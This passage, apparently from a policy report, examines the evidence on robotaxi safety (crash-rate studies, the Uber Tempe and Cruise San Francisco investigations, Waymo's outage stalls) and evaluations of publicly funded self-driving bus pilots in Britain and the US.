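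Making both changes at once leaves a reduction of about 59%. This test is deliberately harsh, because people do fail to report many crashes and an empty car has no passenger to injure.

The human average also includes people in old cars, but this explains little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Drunk drivers are harder to exclude from the average, because nobody has good local figures for how many miles they drive.

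### What outsiders found

The strongest independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). IIHS removed duplicates, crashes on private land and incidents that were not crashes from the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. It then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard, so the raw count is a poor match for police records of crashes involving human drivers.

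Of those that passed, 64 involved Waymo cars operating without a driver, over about 50 million miles. Their crash rate was 68% below the human rate in the same places, and their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own estimate. By city, IIHS found reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small.

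Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while IIHS found 35% fewer crashes there. The two figures cover different years, and IIHS also counted crashes that only damaged property. Which figure is more useful to a city official depends on whether the official is worried about all collisions or about injuries. IIHS had to rely on mileage data that Waymo discloses voluntarily, and it could not calculate a rate for Zoox or Cruise.

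Chen and Shladover had avoided this problem in San Francisco, where state regulators collected mileage from several companies. They compared Uber's human drivers in 2020 with supervised test cars and with the driverless fleets of Waymo and Cruise up to August 2023. Per mile, supervised cars crashed about as often as Uber drivers, while Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often and Cruise's more often. Chen and Shladover warned that the samples were too small to show whether the systems were safer than people.

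Jang compared the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. This does not require mileage, so the study could include every company that reports. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit them from behind, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. The method does not measure how many crashes there are, so a fleet with this pattern could still crash too often.

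### Dawn, dusk and turning

A regulator might use findings about types of crash to restrict particular hours or manoeuvres. The best-known findings of this kind come from Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). According to Jang's summary, the paper compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automation against 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in matched scenarios. The automated vehicles did better in most scenarios, but their crashes were 5.25 times as frequent as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk, and 1.98 times as frequent when turning.

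The data have serious limits. They combine automated driving systems (ADS) with Level 2 systems, which a driver supervises. Company reports include minor contacts, but the police records they are compared with leave most of them out. Crash records also do not show how many miles each group drove at dusk.

Missing mileage alone could produce a result this large. Suppose a test fleet does 10% of its driving at dawn and dusk while human drivers do 2%, and both are equally safe at all hours. Then 10% of the fleet's crashes and 2% of the human crashes will happen in twilight, which gives an odds ratio of

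(0.10 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 5.4

A later study by Jang reached a different result on turning. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 than of human drivers' crashes, between 0.23 and 0.46 times as large. An AI model classified the crashes from the companies' descriptions and matched the federal coding of crash type 74% of the time, but the finding held in most of Jang's checks for classification errors. Jang does not regard the two studies as contradictory, because they address different questions and cover different vehicles. Neither Jang nor Waymo gives a separate crash rate for dawn and dusk.

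The result is a good reason to ask each company for its miles and crashes by hour, and to require supervised miles at dusk before driverless ones, but a ban on driving at dusk would be premature. A fleet might crash five times as often at dusk as at noon and still crash less often than human drivers on the same roads at dusk. A ban would then leave its passengers riding with more dangerous drivers. A ban on left turns has even less support, since it would also force cars to take longer routes.

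### The Michigan driving test

Crash records come too late for an official who must decide whether to let a new system onto the road. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan propose an examination with two tests that an outside body could run first, without access to the company's software.

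The Behavioral Competency Test resembles a human driving test and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in or a pedestrian who crosses the road. For the cut-in, researchers extracted 11,701 real examples from traffic data and calculated how hard the car must brake to avoid a collision in each test case. A high-risk case requires braking that fewer than 1% of the human drivers used. The car attempts each case three times and fails the skill if it collides even once.

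The Driving Intelligence Test runs the driving software through whole journeys in simulated traffic. Serious conflicts are rare in ordinary traffic, so the simulator makes other drivers behave dangerously more often and then corrects the result. For example, if drivers run red lights 1,000 times as often as in real traffic, the simulator counts each resulting crash as one-thousandth of a crash.

The team tried both tests on Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, and published the results in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It collided in 79% of runs with a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, 71% with an oncoming vehicle straying into its lane and 56% with a vehicle turning left in front of it. (The team's earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale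 Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), gives six passes in its abstract and eight in its text. The 2026 results list eight failures, so the second figure was probably a slip.)

A car can pass a test and still drive poorly. Autoware never hit a pedestrian at crosswalks, but it usually waited several seconds after the person had left its path, which could delay the traffic behind it.

In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware averaged three crashes per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, a car would crash about 150 times in California's minimum of 50,000 supervised miles if nobody intervened, so even this modest amount of testing should be enough to detect the problem. The team also found a fault in simulation that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position, and the developers fixed it after the team reported it.

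These results show that the tests can identify a poor system. They reveal little about commercial robotaxis, because Autoware is largely a research tool. The team also tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving on the university's track, using a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The Tesla passed all five cases in each of two skills. The team presented the track work only as a demonstration, and five passes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 45% in either skill.

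A larger gap is that the tests did not examine Autoware's cameras or other sensors, because the team gave Autoware the location of every other road user. The intended conditions were also limited to daytime, sunny or cloudy weather, and roads with speed limits up to 30 miles per hour.

### Evidence for lifting a limit

If a company asks a regulator to lift a permit's ban on driverless operation at night, fleet crash data and closed-track tests are relevant to different parts of the request.

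| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Track test | Whether the real car sees a dummy pedestrian in the dark and stops | How often such situations arise, and how the car handles ones nobody staged |
| Simulator | An estimated crash rate that includes rare events, and faults nobody thought to look for | Whether the simulated people and sensors are realistic |
| Supervised road miles | How the car copes with real night traffic, including near misses | What would have happened without the safety driver, and the rate of severe crashes |
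| Driverless road miles | The actual crash rate, given enough miles | Nothing can be known until the limit has gone |

A regulator can check one kind of evidence against another. If the simulator predicts one hard stop every 100 miles at night and the supervised cars record one every 20 miles, the regulator should put little trust in the simulator's estimate of the crash rate. If the two agree, the estimate is more credible, though still unproven. The regulator could then allow a small driverless fleet at night and enlarge it as crash data accumulate.

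### Whether restrictions changed the crash rate

None of these records or studies shows that a legal restriction changed a fleet's crash rate. Differences between cities are large enough to hide any effect of state law. Among Waymo's five areas, the reduction in injury crashes is largest in San Francisco (90%) and smallest in Los Angeles (65%), although both are under California's permits. Phoenix (71%), Austin (84%) and Atlanta (87%) fall between them under the looser rules of Arizona, Texas and Georgia.

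Differences between companies can also hide the effect of the rules on crashes. Waymo and Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco under the same two state agencies, but Chen and Shladover estimated that Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate and Cruise's was above it.

A restriction can also prevent crashes by making the fleet drive less, even if its crash rate per mile stays the same. Whether the public benefits depends on how people make the trips the fleet no longer provides.

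To isolate the effect of a limit, a researcher would need crash counts and mileage by hour, street, weather and software version, from before and after the limit began. If California's DMV barred one company from driving in rain, the researcher could compare the company's crash record in California with that of the same software in a state where it still drove in rain. California's monthly mileage reports began only in late August 2026, and the federal order still doesn't require companies to report mileage.

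## Case investigations in Tempe and San Francisco

Crash rates have not shown whether any legal limit makes a fleet safer, so much of the argument about test rules relies on a few well-documented failures. An investigation can establish what a car did second by second, what officials knew and what the rules allowed. It can prove that a kind of failure is possible under a given set of rules, but not how often it happens. Investigators also choose cases because something went wrong, so tests that ended without incident under the same rules never get the same scrutiny. Any claim that a different rule would have prevented the harm is a judgement about events that never happened, though some of these judgements are much better supported than others.

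### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system (ADS) struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them.

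The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, travelling at about 44 miles per hour on a dry road with working street lights. Its sensors first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Kept its speed |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | Kept its speed |
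| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | Kept its speed |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, stationary | Kept its speed |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | Kept its speed |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Held back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |

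Uber's software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, because the company had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. A few of those positions would have shown her moving steadily towards the car's lane.

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had deliberately programmed the one-second delay in braking to avoid violent stops for false alarms. It expected the human operator to take over in a real emergency, but the car did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber had also programmed the car to brake hard only if that would prevent a collision, not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

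Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off in autonomous mode, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulation, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's walk and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real benefit was probably smaller. However, in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British organization, the factory car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

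That left the operator in the driver's seat as the remaining safeguard. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road. This time she looked up about one second before the impact. NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond.

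NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it traced that failure partly to Uber. People are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and Uber had weakened its safeguards against this. It put two people in each test car until autumn 2017, then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. From these few reviews, it still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in the field.

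Uber could also have anticipated the fault in the software. The company trained its operators to watch for people crossing mid-block, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them during tests. The NTSB counted Herzberg's decision to cross mid-block, possibly influenced by methamphetamine, as a contributing factor, but a company testing in a city has to expect pedestrians who break the rules.

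### What Arizona and NHTSA asked of Uber

Under an executive order from 2015, Arizona required only that someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. Uber did not have to apply for permission, describe its precautions or report on its tests. A second order, signed 17 days before the crash, required companies that tested with nobody in the car to submit a written declaration, but the state had no process for checking it. Companies with an operator on board had to follow only the ordinary law. In effect, Arizona treated having a person present as a sufficient safeguard and did not ask how the company would keep that person's attention on the road.

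NTSB listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. It recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts review the plan before granting a permit. When NTSB adopted its report in November 2019, Arizona had not changed its requirements for tests with a person on board. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but Uber had already stopped testing the day after it.

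NHTSA invited companies to submit a report covering 12 safety topics but did not publish any evaluation of the reports. Only 16 companies had submitted one by the time NTSB finished its investigation, although California alone had issued 62 testing permits. NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including how it monitored its operators. NHTSA has since required companies to report crashes, but a company that adds self-driving equipment to an ordinary car can still start testing without federal approval.

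### Which permit condition could have saved Herzberg

Street lights lit Herzberg's path, and the car's radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her in good time, so darkness was not the main problem. The software misjudged her, and it would probably have misjudged someone crossing mid-block at noon in the same way. A ban on night testing would have kept the car off North Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., but the same danger would probably have remained in daytime tests.

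A limit of 25 miles per hour would have been more useful. At that speed the car would have taken about nine and a half seconds to cover the 350 feet, and an impact would have had about 40% of the energy of the actual one. Herzberg might have crossed the car's lane before it arrived, or survived being hit. But the limit would not have corrected the software or made the operator look up. Uber adopted this limit, along with several other changes, when it resumed testing in December 2018.

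A mileage minimum would have made no difference. Uber's cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles if every trip was a full lap. That is 11 times the mileage California now requires before a company may remove the driver from a car, and Uber had not tried to remove the driver here.

Live monitoring of the operator is the best candidate. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The chime alone might have come too late on the final approach. If it had sounded after three seconds, the operator would have had about one second to look up, understand the scene and start braking, because the car needed roughly two seconds to stop. But seven of her glances away in the last three minutes lasted three seconds or more, so repeated chimes and reports would probably have made her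 stop streaming well before she reached Herzberg.

A second operator might have had the same effect, since few operators would watch television with a colleague in the car. In July 2018, with Tempe in mind, Pennsylvania began requiring companies that wanted the state's permit to test above 25 miles per hour to put a second operator in the car or give a single operator enhanced training. Training alone would probably have changed little in Tempe. The operator had completed a three-week course that included exercises on jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in late 2017.

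An expert review like the one NTSB recommended could have identified the lone operator, the disabled Volvo brakes and the one-second delay as weaknesses before the crash, depending on what the reviewers asked. Uber also tested in San Francisco, where California required a permit and trained drivers, but its whole fleet of these Volvos used the same software. NTSB praised California and Pennsylvania for having a safety-driven process, but acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether state rules of this kind worked.

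### Two regulators and a city without a veto

Unlike Arizona, California had an application process, which it divided between the DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The DMV judges whether a vehicle can drive safely, while the CPUC judges how each company will protect its riders. If the DMV suspends a company's deployment permit, the company immediately loses the CPUC's permission too. San Francisco may comment on an application to the CPUC but cannot block it.

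This division made it easy for each agency to leave the city's complaints to another. When Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, applied to charge for driverless rides in November 2021, San Francisco told the CPUC that Cruise's cars stopped in traffic lanes to pick up and drop off passengers. Cruise replied that the DMV was responsible for assessing whether its cars could recognize legal parking spaces and respond to emergency vehicles, and that the city was responsible for enforcing traffic law. San Francisco and three other cities then pointed out that police could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation. In *Resolution TL-19137* (2022), the CPUC acknowledged that stopping in traffic was risky, noted that the safety of the technology was the DMV's responsibility, approved the application, and promised to collect data on incidents.

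Cruise had been able to charge fares since February 2022, but only with a safety driver. The approval of 2 June 2022 was California's first for paid rides without one, and it came with limits on most aspects of the service:

- The cars could carry passengers only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.
- They had to stay on selected streets, outside the dense downtown core and away from light rail.
- They could not exceed 30 miles per hour.
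- They could not operate in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow, as the CPUC announcement set out.
- Cruise's proposed fleet was 30 electric cars.

Cruise itself had proposed most of these limits, based on the operational design domain (ODD) that the DMV had approved. The CPUC required Cruise to submit a revised passenger safety plan and wait for approval before changing the permitted hours, area, road types, speeds or weather. Cruise objected, but the commission kept the requirement.

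San Francisco, Sacramento, Oakland and Los Angeles asked for the same review before the fleet could grow beyond 30 cars. The CPUC refused, although it accepted that a larger fleet might affect safety. The commission had little evidence either way, and its staff wrote that they could not describe the cars' net effect on safety. Self-driving cars had covered fewer than two million miles in the CPUC's pilot passenger services, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of them.

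In December 2022 Cruise asked to serve all of San Francisco at any hour, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145*. City officials had already begun to collect evidence against expansion. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reports that they documented dozens of cases in which self-driving cars stopped unexpectedly and impeded traffic. The city asked the CPUC to set safety requirements first and expand the service in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). On 10 August 2023 the commissioners voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout the city, day and night.

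A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency. The DMV had no power at the time to order a smaller fleet, so it asked Cruise to halve the number of cars on the road. About eight days after the other state agency had lifted a set of limits, Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

### The collision of 2 October 2023

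At about 9:29 p.m., a Nissan with a human driver struck a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over the woman and stopped. It then moved forward about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath, reaching 7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

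Cruise had designed this second movement as a safety measure, to bring the car to a minimal risk condition after a collision, in this case by pulling over. But the software had lost track of the woman and did not detect her under the car. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) identifies two precautions that could have prevented the dragging: making cars wait for a remote worker's confirmation before moving after a crash with a pedestrian, and keeping a safety driver on board while the technology was still in development.

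The limits of June 2022 would have kept Cruise's paid service away from that corner at that time, because the corner was downtown and the permitted hours began half an hour later. This supports the limits less strongly than it may seem, because Cruise also had a driverless testing permit that might have allowed an empty car to be there. The software fault would also have remained and could have injured someone on a permitted street after 10 p.m.

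### What Cruise told each agency

The most detailed account of the next day comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors. Cruise filed the firm's report with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024).

At the scene that night, a contractor photographed a trail of blood along the car's path. Cruise's remote assistance staff also seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, according to Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that senior managers knew that night. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted about the dragging on the company's internal chat. More than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials that day, knew about it before the meetings.

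Cruise's managers were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. In early messages to some regulators, the company said only that its car had stopped after hitting the woman, according to documents described in Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024). For the briefings on 3 October, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the car dragging her, but not to mention the dragging aloud. Its staff assumed officials would notice the dragging and ask about it.

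| Body | What it received on 3 October | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, and a discussion of the dragging | Had no power over the permits |
| San Francisco Mayor's Office | A video over a poor connection | Had no power over the permits |
| NHTSA | A video over a poor connection, then a full copy within hours | Announced an investigation on 16 October |
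| California DMV, with the state highway patrol | A video that, by the DMV's account, ended at the first stop | Obtained the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise on 24 October |
| CPUC | No video, because by Cruise's account the commission declined to see it | Ordered Cruise on 1 December to show why it should not face sanctions |

Journalists saw only a clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

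NHTSA opened the first formal investigation, and the DMV was the first agency to take the cars off the road. The DMV learned of the second movement from NHTSA, a spokesperson told CalMatters (2023), and then asked Cruise for the missing footage. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the department acted because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It suspended the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit with "no set time" for the suspension to end, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023).

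Cruise's staff disputed that they had shown the DMV a shortened video. Quinn Emanuel concluded that they had played the full version or tried to, though a forensic review could not determine which version the DMV saw. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no evidence of intent to mislead regulators.

That conclusion warrants caution because Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and General Motors and did not interview any of the officials. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out those of General Motors. A poor video connection also cannot explain why Cruise's first written crash reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. In November 2024, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

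Cruise paid a $112,500 penalty to the CPUC, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine, about $2.1 million in all. It also recalled 950 cars to change their software. Losing its permits damaged the business far more than the fines did, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

### Whether two regulators were better than one

The overlap did expose the omission. If the DMV had been the only agency involved, it would have had only a video that ended too soon, from a company that volunteered nothing more. It might eventually have learned the truth from the police, a journalist or the injured woman's lawyers, but it actually learned it from another regulator that had received a fuller version.

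The overlap also made it easier for Cruise to give agencies partial accounts. The city agencies heard the fullest account on 3 October but had no power to suspend Cruise's permits. The DMV had that power but lacked the facts. It received the complete video on 13 October, ten days after NHTSA had it, and suspended the permits 11 days later. At the same pace, it would have suspended them on 14 October if it had received the video on 3 October.

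Two agencies discovered the omission by comparing what they had received from Cruise. This differs somewhat from the benefit predicted by redundancy theory, because the agencies relied on Cruise's recordings and did not gather independent evidence about the second movement. A duty to send the raw recording to every responsible agency at once could have removed the ten-day gap. A single regulator with a right to that recording might have done just as well. The case therefore supports direct access to a company's data more clearly than it supports any particular number of agencies.

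The DMV's separate power to suspend mattered. The CPUC had approved Cruise's expansion less than eight weeks before the collision, and an agency may be slow to reverse a decision it has just defended. The CPUC asked Cruise for data on 5 October but did not begin formal proceedings against it until December. By then the matter was less urgent, because the DMV's suspension had already ended the paid service.

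### The power cut of December 2025

Two years after the Cruise collision, cars waiting for a person's approval blocked streets across San Francisco. Making an uncertain car wait had been the obvious precaution after the collision. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections. The outage also affected the mobile networks that the cars use to reach remote staff, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

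Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. With so many lights out, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Suppose 50 workers can each answer one request a minute. If 40 requests a minute arrive on a normal evening, hardly any car waits. If an outage raises the number to 150, the queue grows by 100 a minute, and a car that asks for help after ten minutes must wait 20 minutes for an answer. A company with an excellent record on ordinary days could still have this weakness.

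The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. Fortune had put the company's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so the 1,500 may be a count of stops rather than separate cars. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve the car in person, and emergency crews moved at least two cars themselves. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation.

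Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. If so, the driving software handled many of them, and the shortage of remote help was a large part of the problem. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it a day later. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported renewed calls for stricter regulation.

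Waymo promised to update its software and emergency procedures, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). Reuters also reported that a California regulator was looking into the stalls, while Particle News named both the DMV and the CPUC. Neither report mentioned a suspension, and Waymo was carrying passengers again before either agency had announced any findings. The contrast with Cruise is understandable, since the DMV had accused Cruise of hiding a fault that injured someone. But the public did not yet know whether the state considered Waymo's problem solved when its cars returned to the streets.

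San Francisco's supervisors held their own hearing on 2 March 2026. Waymo apologized and agreed that the city relied too heavily on emergency crews to move the company's cars. It declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had for each car, or when it would have more workers. The supervisors could ask these questions but had no power to withhold a permit if the company refused to answer.

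A 2024 California law, AB 1777, had already addressed part of the problem by providing for emergency telephone lines and geofencing messages, but its requirements were not yet binding in December 2025 because companies had until July 2026 to comply. The DMV's new immobilization reports cover how long each stalled car stood in traffic, which is one of the facts Waymo would not give the supervisors.

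A company that answers its phones quickly may still lack the staff to clear a sudden queue of cars. China's limit of three cars per remote operator addresses that problem directly, though it would be expensive for a large fleet. A cap on fleet size would also have helped. In 2022, four cities wanted the CPUC to review Cruise's growth when its fleet reached thirty cars, and thirty stalled cars would have been a much smaller obstacle than hundreds. The review might have approved a larger fleet, but it would have given officials a reason to ask how many cars the company could rescue at once.

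## Evaluations of publicly funded pilot programmes

Private investors paid for the robotaxis that Cruise and Waymo ran in San Francisco, but many self-driving buses and shuttles have run only while a government paid much of the cost. In KPMG's index, such pilots counted in a country's favour regardless of their results.

### What governments pay for

Most support comes as grants that cover part of a project's cost. Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, ran a competition called *Commercialising Connected and Automated Mobility*, which offered up to £40 million for early commercial services, in amounts from £500,000 to £9 million.

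Governments also pay for test sites. Innovate UK's *Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Testbed Competition Results* reports that £55 million was available for British sites. At one site, the proposed grant would cover half of the £6.1 million that the company Millbrook Proving Ground expected to spend and all of the £3.9 million expected from its public partner, the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

A city can instead hire a company to run a service, as Detroit did. Governments can also pay for officials' time. Britain's Regulators' Pioneer Fund does this, and every regulator and local authority interviewed for Kantar's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund round 2 case studies* said they could not have carried out their projects without the money. Those projects did not involve self-driving vehicles, but a motor-vehicle department that has to judge safety cases might need this kind of funding more than money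 for another shuttle.

Funders usually hope that a pilot will develop an industry, inform the rules and serve passengers. These aims need different evidence. For example, engineers may learn a lot from a bus that runs almost empty, and high ridership doesn't mean that a regulator has learned anything. When an evaluation mixes the aims, evaluators can nearly always find one that went well.

### What would have happened anyway

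Evaluators use "additionality" to mean the part of a result that would not have happened without the public money. Suppose a company would have spent £4 million on a trial by itself. If a £5 million grant persuades it to contribute £5 million of its own, the trial grows to £10 million, and the grant has added £6 million of activity. If the company would have spent £9 million anyway, the same grant would have added only £1 million, although the trial and its accounts would look the same.

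Private spending alongside a grant is therefore weak evidence of additionality, though funders often present it that way. The European Union and industry each committed up to €500 million to the CCAM Partnership for research on automated driving, according to the European Commission's *Connected, Cooperative and Automated Mobility* (2022). The partnership's summary of an external evaluation, *Horizon Europe and the green transition interim evaluation support study*, reports under "additionality" that private investment had reached 62% of its target by 2023. This shows how much companies spent, but not how much of it they would have spent without the partnership.

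Most American evidence comes from the recipients' own accounts. *Transportation Demonstration Grants* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined SMART, a federal programme for advanced transport technology. Of the 17 recipients GAO interviewed, six said their projects might not have started without the grant, and seven said it sped up their projects. GAO warned that these answers do not represent all recipients. The 17 included all eight first-year recipients that later won a second, larger grant. Those eight made up nearly half of the interviews but only 14% of the 59 first-year projects.

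SMART's records would allow a better test, because officials rated 235 applications "highly recommended" but funded only 103. An evaluator could check how many of the other 132 projects went ahead anyway. If 90% of the funded projects and 50% of the unfunded ones went ahead, the grants would have made the difference for about 40% of the funded projects. The comparison would be imperfect, because senior officials chose which applications to fund and some rejected applicants may have won grants later, but it would be much stronger evidence than asking winners whether they needed the money.

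### Two British bus pilots

Britain has funded self-driving projects through its coordinating office, CCAV, since 2015. The office aimed to make the country "one of the world's premier development locations" for these vehicles, according to CCAV's *UK Connected & Autonomous Vehicle Research & Development Projects 2018* (2018). The UK government's *CAM 2025* put joint government and industry funding at more than £400 million, for over 90 projects and 200 organizations.

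CAVForth, the most visible of these pilots, began running five full-size buses in May 2023 on a 14-mile route between a park-and-ride site in Fife and a transport interchange in Edinburgh, at up to 50 miles per hour. The project cost an estimated £6.1 million, and the UK government paid more than two-thirds, according to the BBC's *'World first' driverless bus service to be dropped*. The buses drove themselves across the Forth Road Bridge and on main roads, with a safety driver at the wheel throughout. A second employee sold tickets and helped passengers, so each bus needed two staff instead of the usual one.

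The service could carry about 10,000 passengers a week but attracted far fewer than the partners had hoped. It ended on 14 February 2025, according to *Ferrytoll to Edinburgh Park with AB1*, a notice from the bus company Stagecoach. The partners said that passenger numbers "did not meet expectations" but that the project had delivered "what was expected from this demonstrator", a statement about technology and regulation rather than passengers.

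Stagecoach also told The Courier (*Fife driverless bus service ends*) that it had always planned to stop in early 2025, in line with the funding. It had chosen the route before the pandemic to serve a busy business park, and commuting then changed. The low passenger numbers may therefore reflect a bad route more than dislike of automation. But Stonham (2025), in *Blow for autonomous bus plans as Stagecoach pulls out of trials*, reported that the company was leaving all its self-driving projects to concentrate on ordinary buses, so government-backed schemes in Cambridge and Fife needed new operators. The withdrawal suggests that Stagecoach saw little commercial future in the technology for now.

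MultiCAV, a five-year project in Oxfordshire, ran two services with electric minibuses in the spring and summer of 2023, first within a business park and then to Didcot railway station. Researchers surveyed and interviewed passengers, people who worked at the park, safety operators and the project's partners, and wrote a separate report on each group, according to the Centre for Transport & Society's *The MultiCAV Autonomous Bus Services*.

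Passengers thought the system drove at least as well as a person in most typical manoeuvres, but they still wanted a member of staff on board. The operators often took over for reasons unrelated to danger, such as to prevent over-cautious braking or to get through a junction where human drivers take risks. The partners admitted that they had struggled in 2018 to find a capable enough vehicle and had to cut back roadside plants that could affect the system.

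The Centre for Transport & Society, a university group, belonged to the project it evaluated, but its conclusions were not especially flattering. It found that automation could save a bus company a large part of its operating costs only if no staff had to be on board, and that roads, technology, passenger assistance and public confidence were not ready for that. Most of the pilot's passengers were regular bus users, and many had prepaid passes, so the pilot could provide little evidence on whether automation attracts people who normally drive.

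### Britain's official evaluations

Several early projects published final reports. VENTURER, a £5 million project in the west of England, involved more than 200 participants and reviewed the regulations as well as the technology, as Traffic Technology Today reported. UK Autodrive tested cars and small electric pods and advised cities on how to prepare for them, according to Highways Magazine's *UK Autodrive project publishes final report*. These reports are useful to engineers and planners, but a project's own account is poor evidence of whether a national programme was worth the money.

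The government has been slow to make that assessment. The Department for Transport's 2022 evaluation programme listed 29 current projects, including trials of electric scooters, but none on self-driving vehicles. The department's *Evaluation Programme 2026* (2026) covers the recent grants through a monitoring study of six transport programmes that Innovate UK has run since 2022. The study uses monitoring data, surveys of funded companies, and interviews with those companies and others in the sector. Its final report is due in 2027.

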